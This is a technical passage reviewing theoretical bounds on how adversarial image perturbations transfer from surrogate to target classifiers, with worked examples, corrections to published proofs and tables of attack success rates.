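Many recent attacks look for a flat maximum, an attacked image around which the surrogate's loss stays high in every direction. Their designers hope that a slightly different classifier will also have a high loss there, whereas a narrow peak might disappear. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, dispute that flatness is enough for an attack to transfer.

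They study the gap D(x) = ℓ_G(x, y) − ℓ_F(x, y) between the two classifiers' losses for the true label. Let r be the length of the perturbation, and let F_y be the surrogate's confidence in the true label. For small perturbations, they bound the average squared gap after the attack:

E[D(A(x))²] ≤ E[D(x)² + C r²‖∇D(x)‖²] + (1 + C) E[r²‖∇ln F_y(A(x))‖²] + 2E[r² × (curvature of ln F_y at A(x))].

C is a constant of at most 1 that depends on the distribution of inputs, and the curvature is the sum of the absolute second derivatives with respect to each pixel. The bound depends on how much the classifiers differ on ordinary inputs, how steep the surrogate's loss is at the attacked image, and how strongly it curves there. A flat maximum can make the last two terms small, but it doesn't reduce the classifiers' difference on ordinary inputs.

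Slope and curvature are also separate quantities. Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the curve sin(x²). The slope is zero at every peak, but the peaks get sharper as x grows, so an attack that only reduces the slope may still end on a narrow peak.

Flatness may still help despite this bound, because the gap can be small even when its upper limit is large. The bound also relies on the restrictive assumption that an attacked input is never more probable than the original. The earlier four-photograph attack violates this assumption by replacing the rarest photograph with the most common one.

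The paper then derives a lower limit on the target's loss, but this step is wrong. If K is the right-hand side of the bound, the paper claims that ℓ_G² ≥ |ℓ_F² − K| on attacked inputs. Suppose the losses of F and G are always 2 and 1, and the perturbation is zero. Then K is 1, and the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 3, which is false. In a correct version, the root mean square loss of G (the square root of its average squared loss) is at least that of F minus √K.

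Researchers still disagree about how much flatness matters. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) contains a theorem that supports flatness, provided that the difference between surrogate and target is controlled. Its experiments also support measuring flatness separately for each surrogate when an attack uses several. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) attributes a new attack's better transfer to flatter maxima, which it illustrates with loss surfaces for four random images. But in the same paper's tests, RAP, an earlier attack that also seeks flat maxima, fooled a MobileNet 89.1% of the time and a vision transformer only 23.7%. The surrogate was a convolutional network, like MobileNet, so flatness on the surrogate was evidently not enough for a target with a very different design.

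## Can assumptions about the data, or distances between models, bound transfer?

Theorem 6 depends on how far an attack shifts the inputs, and the gradient bounds depend on how two classifiers' losses respond to a small change in the input. A transfer bound can also start from assumptions about how ordinary images are generated, or it can treat the classifiers as random draws and measure the distance between populations of models.

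### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* assumes that ordinary images come from a generator M, a function that turns random numbers into images. Its input z is a list of d independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The paper also assumes that M is smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance t moves the image M(z) by at most Lt, for some constant L. It also allows limits that are not proportional to t.

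Call a perturbation v of an image x "shared" if it changes the outputs of both classifiers, so that F(x + v) ≠ F(x) and G(x + v) ≠ G(x). By Theorem 3 of the paper, the probability that a random ordinary image has a shared perturbation of length at most R is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−R²/(2L²)) − 2P(D).

The exponential term accounts for images that are too far from any change of label, and it shrinks quickly once R exceeds L. P(D) is the share of ordinary images on which F and G disagree. The theorem requires the two classifiers to agree but not to be accurate, so it also covers a poor surrogate whose mistakes match the target's. It also requires that, for every label, P(D) plus the share of images to which F gives that label be at most ½.

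The proof uses a fact about normal distributions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of z values has probability at least ½, the points within distance t of it have probability at least Φ(t), in any number of dimensions. For t = 2, this lower bound is 97.7%.

1. Pick a label, such as "cat", and let S be the set of z for which neither classifier labels M(z) "cat". The condition on labels gives S a probability of at least ½.
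2. By the inequality, nearly every z outside S has some z′ in S within a distance R/L. The exceptions make up at most a fraction √(π/2) × exp(−R²/(2L²)) of the points outside S.
3. The generator is smooth, so M(z′) is within a distance R of M(z). Let v be the difference between the two images.
4. If F and G both label M(z) "cat", then v changes both outputs. Repeating this for every label and removing the images on which F and G disagree gives the theorem.

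The last step removes more than it has to. The points outside S include every image that *either* classifier labels "cat". Summed over all labels, the shares of such images come to 1 + P(D), but the proof uses only 1. If c is the exponential term with its factor √(π/2), the full sum gives a guarantee of 1 − c − (1 + c)P(D). When c is small, this nearly halves the amount that disagreement subtracts from the guarantee.

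Suppose there are ten equally common labels, F and G each have a risk of 5%, and they disagree on 10% of ordinary images, the maximum possible at that risk.

| R | Guarantee in the theorem | Guarantee with the full count |
|---|---|---|
| L | 4% | 6% |
| 2L | 63% | 71% |
| 3L | 79% | 88% |

Whether 2L is small depends on the length of an image. If L is 1 and images are about as long as z, their typical length is √d. With d = 100, that length is 10, so a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of it. In the earlier model of a colour image as 150,528 independent normal numbers, the generator outputs z itself, so L is 1 and the typical length is 388. A perturbation of length 2 is about 0.5% of that length.

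When classifiers have only two labels, one label must cover at least half of the images, so the condition on labels holds only if P(D) is zero. The paper describes the condition as a simplification, and the inequality gives a result without it. For example, suppose F and G each use both labels equally often and their disagreements are evenly split. If P(D) is 0.1, then S has probability 0.45 for each label, and the guarantee for R = 2L is 84%.

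### Shared perturbations exist, but who can find them?

The theorem proves that a shared perturbation exists for most images, but it does not construct one. The point z′ in the proof must be one where both classifiers' outputs have changed, and checking this requires access to G. An attacker who has only F can search for a nearby image on which F's output changes, but that image may be in the disagreement set D, where G still gives the original label. F and G rarely disagree on random images, but the attacker chooses images close to F's boundary, where disagreements may be concentrated.

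Unlike Theorem 6, this result therefore does not show that a successful attack on F also works on G. In the proof, v may depend on the image and on both classifiers, so the proof supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that attackers could "in principle" fool different classifiers with a single perturbation that does not depend on the classifier.

The theorem also counts any change of output as a success, even if the new output is correct, and this leads to a limit like the one on Theorem 6. The rule that assigns each image its true class is a classifier, so it can replace both F and G, and the two then never disagree. If no true class covers more than half of the images, the theorem therefore implies that a perturbation of length at most R can change the true class of at least a share 1 − c of them. If q is the actual share, then 1 − c is at most q, and the theorem's guarantee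 for the original F and G is at most q − 2P(D).

If small perturbations never change what a photograph shows, q is zero, the bound is vacuous, and no generator that produces these photographs can have a small L. The paper similarly concludes that if human vision resists small perturbations, smooth generators with many random inputs cannot describe natural images.

### How close is the generator bound to real classifiers?

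The paper's experiments test a related theorem, which gives an upper bound on how much an image must be altered before a single classifier changes its label. The researchers trained two generators, each taking 100 random inputs, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They estimated the perturbation length within which at least a quarter of the images change label. The table gives these lengths as a percentage of the average image length. In the third column, the altered image must be one that the generator can produce, while in the fourth it can be any image.

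| Classifier | Theoretical maximum | Measured, generator images only | Measured, any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The bound is true but loose. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks change their output after perturbations more than 400 times shorter than the theoretical maximum. Allowing images that the generator cannot produce accounts for a factor of about 20 to 30. Measuring changes to the generator's input z instead of to the image makes L irrelevant, but the maximum is still about five to six times the measured values for these networks. The smoothness assumption therefore accounts for a factor of only about three.

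Estimating the smoothness is also difficult. The researchers took 100 random values of z and used gradient steps to search for the nearby z′ that changed the image most. This search may miss the largest change, which would make the theoretical maximum look lower than it is. They also prove a version of the single-classifier bound for data that a generator only approximates, but they do not extend the transfer theorem to such data.

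### A distance between populations of models

Theorem 6 fixes the two classifiers and treats the images as random. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* instead fixes one attacked image x′ and treats the classifiers as random. The attacker draws surrogates from a distribution P_S, and the target comes from another distribution P_T. A loss between 0 and 1 measures the attack's failure on a classifier, and the transfer gap is the average loss on targets minus the average loss on surrogates.

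The paper's general theorem bounds this gap by a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It lets the user choose the kind of divergence. The total variation case is short enough to derive here. Let the loss be 1 if the attack fails and 0 if it succeeds. The models on which x′ fails form a set, so the failure rate on targets exceeds the failure rate on surrogates by at most TV(P_S, P_T), which means that

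Pr(x′ fools a random target) ≥ Pr(x′ fools a random surrogate) − TV(P_S, P_T).

If an attacked image fools 95% of surrogates and the distance is 0.10, it fools at least 85% of targets. Lemma 5 uses the same step, but with sets of inputs instead of sets of models.

The published version replaces the full distance with a smaller one: the largest difference in average failure between targets and surrogates on any attacked image that is within the radius and has an average failure on surrogates of at most r. The proof is immediate, since the difference for one image in this set cannot exceed the largest difference in the set. The bound is therefore hard to fault, but it is not very informative, because anyone who knew the largest difference would already know a great deal about transfer.

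Unlike Theorem 6, the bound does not require accurate classifiers or a covert attack, and it remains useful if the attack leaves the true class unchanged. However, it applies to a random target, and it becomes trivial for a single surrogate F and a single target G, because two distributions that each contain one model have a total variation distance of 1 unless the models are the same. The restricted distance is also 1 if even one image within the radius fools F but not G.

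Other divergences penalize different mismatches. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence most heavily penalizes a weakness that targets have and surrogates lack. Suppose 30% of targets react one way to an attacked image and the rest react another way. If 10% of surrogates react like that 30%, the divergence is at least 0.15. If only 1% do, it is at least 0.78, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero. An attacker should therefore include at least a few surrogates of every kind the target might be.

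No attacker can compute these distances without the targets, and the paper calls the terms that involve them intractable. It gives an explicit formula only for the other part of the problem, which is that an attacker tests an image on a finite number K of surrogates instead of the whole distribution P_S. That formula adds a margin of roughly

√( (n/2) × ln(1 + R²/s²) / (2(K − 1)) ),

where n is the number of pixel values and s is the radius of the neighbourhood in which the attack must keep working. The paper's ImageNet experiments use images with 268,203 pixel values and 200 surrogates. If s equals R and both use the same norm, the margin is about 15, although the loss can be at most 1. A smaller s makes it larger still. Bringing this margin below 1 would take more than 46,000 surrogates.

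### The attack built on the bound

The bound is vacuous at this scale, but it led to an attack called DRAP. The researchers took five pretrained networks: two convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and one adversarially trained network of each type. They trained each for 40 more passes through the data and saved a copy after every pass, for a total of 200 surrogates.

DRAP goes through these surrogates one at a time. After a few initial rounds, it looks for the small shift of the attacked image that most weakens the attack on the current surrogate, then adjusts the image so that the attack would work despite that shift. The tests used 1,000 images and 31 target networks, with a max-norm radius of 4/255 for untargeted attacks and 16/255 for targeted ones. SIA, which transforms different regions of an image in different ways, was the strongest earlier attack on average.

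| Targets | DRAP, untargeted | SIA, untargeted | DRAP, targeted | SIA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 80.3% | 82.9% | 77.6% | 62.0% |
| Ordinary transformers and relatives | 42.6% | 49.2% | 56.4% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional networks | 24.9% | 17.5% | 13.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained transformers and relatives | 20.2% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
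| All 31 | 46.2% | 45.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% |

DRAP's advantage is large for targeted attacks but about one percentage point overall for untargeted ones, where SIA does better on ordinary networks. The comparison favours DRAP because the earlier attacks used only the five pretrained networks, not the 200 saved copies.

In a more direct test of the idea behind the bound, the researchers removed all surrogates of one type and attacked targets of that type. Without ordinary convolutional surrogates, success on ordinary convolutional targets fell by 32.5 percentage points. The drop was 7.4 points for ordinary transformers, 3.6 for adversarially trained transformers and 1.2 for adversarially trained convolutional networks. Removing a type of surrogate therefore reduced transfer to that type, but by widely varying amounts. When the researchers instead removed the search for a flat region, the overall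 success rate fell from about 46% to 43.6%.

The table also shows how large the distance between populations can be. DRAP's untargeted images fool ordinary convolutional networks about 60 percentage points more often than they fool adversarially trained transformers. An average difference cannot exceed the largest one, so the distance between these two groups is at least about 0.60 if it covers all of these images. If all the surrogates were ordinary convolutional networks and all the targets were adversarially trained transformers, the highest success rate the bound could guarantee would be about 40%, even for an attack that fooled every surrogate.

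### Dependence among surrogates

Attackers often use several surrogate models, hoping that an image that fools all of them will also fool other models. This works less well if the surrogates are near copies of each other. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure the dependence between N surrogates as the total variation distance between their joint distribution J and the distribution J₀ they would have if drawn independently.

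Suppose each of two surrogates is equally likely to be model 1 or model 2. If they are independent, the four possible pairs each have probability ¼. If the second surrogate is always a copy of the first, only two pairs can occur, each with probability ½, and the total variation distance between J and J₀ is ½. If a third surrogate is also always a copy of the first, the distance is ¾, and it approaches 1 as the number of copies grows.

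The bound concerns the classifiers' loss on attacked images, which is high when the attack works and never exceeds β. On average, the loss of the targets differs from that of the surrogates by at most

2β × TV(J, J₀) + √( aβ²/(2(a − 1)N) × (I + (ln H)/a) ).

Here a is any number above 1, and H is a second measure of dependence, which equals 1 when the surrogates are independent. I is the mutual information between the surrogates and the attacked image, or how much one can learn from the image about which surrogates the attacker used. A high I suggests that the attack exploits peculiarities of those surrogates. In the example with two copies, the first term alone equals β, so the bound is vacuous.

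For independent surrogates, the first term and ln H are zero, and for large a the bound approaches β√(I/(2N)), which shrinks as N grows if I grows more slowly than N. But I can be large. For example, an attack on a CIFAR-10 image that moves each of the 3,072 pixel values up or down by a fixed amount could reveal up to 3,072 bits about the surrogates, or about 2,129 nats, the unit the formula uses. In that worst case, the attacker would need more than 1,000 independent surrogates for a bound below β.

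The paper's main theorem instead bounds the "transferability error", or how far an attack falls short of the best possible attack within the same radius. If the N surrogates are independent and losses lie between 0 and 1, one choice of the theorem's free parameter gives a term of about √(170/N) at 95% confidence. This term is 3.1 for the largest ensemble in the experiments, which had 18 surrogates. Even an attack with zero transferability error may fail on most models, because the best attack within the radius may also fail on them.

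Yao and colleagues advise attackers to use more surrogates and to make them more diverse. Part of their argument for diversity splits the average squared loss in two:

average loss = (average output − y)² + variance of the outputs.

They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Suppose the true label is y = 1, and half of the models output 1 while the other half output −1. The average output is 0, so each part is 1 and the total loss is 2. If every model outputs −1, diversity is 0 but the total loss is 4. The attack therefore does best when all the models are wrong, and disagreement among them is not a benefit in itself. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between the two parts.

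Their experiments support the advice about the number of surrogates better than the advice about diversity. They trained 54 small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, and used these networks as surrogates to attack a larger network, ResNet-18. Adding surrogates consistently raised the success rate. But the variance had little influence on the result, because it was about a tenth of the loss as the attack progressed, and about a hundredth in the CIFAR-10 test with growing ensembles.

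Both bounds from Yao and colleagues assume that targets come from the same distribution as surrogates. To justify this, they cite Lemma 5 of *TRS* and suggest that targets and surrogates could both be drawn from the distribution of all low-risk models. But low risk alone does not ensure that they share a distribution. An attacker who downloads five similar networks has not drawn them at random from all accurate models, and in the earlier ImageNet results, PGD fooled one accurate network almost four times as often as another. Lemma 5 avoids this problem by requiring the attack to be covert, which the ensemble bounds do not require.

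Yao and colleagues also mention a 2023 analysis by Zhao and colleagues, separate from the 2022 comparison of transfer attacks, which they summarize as showing that a smaller discrepancy between surrogate and target can limit transfer. This can be consistent with the bound behind DRAP, where a small distance guarantees transfer, because total variation distance bounds the difference between two success rates in both directions. If surrogates and targets are close, an attack that fools 95% of surrogates must fool most targets, and one that fools only 5% of surrogates must fail on most targets.

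### The bounds compared

The table compares these results with the earlier ones. "Guarantees" means the bound sets a minimum for transfer, and "limits" means it sets a maximum.

| Bound | What it compares | Main assumptions | Guarantees or limits transfer? | Can its terms be estimated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 6 and its reverse | Ordinary and attacked inputs | Two accurate classifiers and a covert attack | Both | Risks and success rates can, but samples give no useful upper limit on ρ |
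| Gradient bounds | Loss gradients of F and G | Smooth losses and a small radius | One theorem guarantees, the other limits | Hardly, because they need extreme values over all inputs |
| Generator theorem | Nearby inputs to the generator, and the outputs of F and G | A smooth generator, rare disagreement and no dominant label | Guarantees that a shared perturbation exists, but not that an attack finds it | Disagreement can, smoothness only roughly |
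| Surrogate and target populations | Distributions of models | A target drawn at random from a known kind of population | Both, in the total variation case | Not without access to the targets |
| Ensemble bound with total variation distance | Actual surrogates and independent ones | Targets from the same distribution as surrogates | Both, on average | Hardly, because they involve distributions over whole networks |
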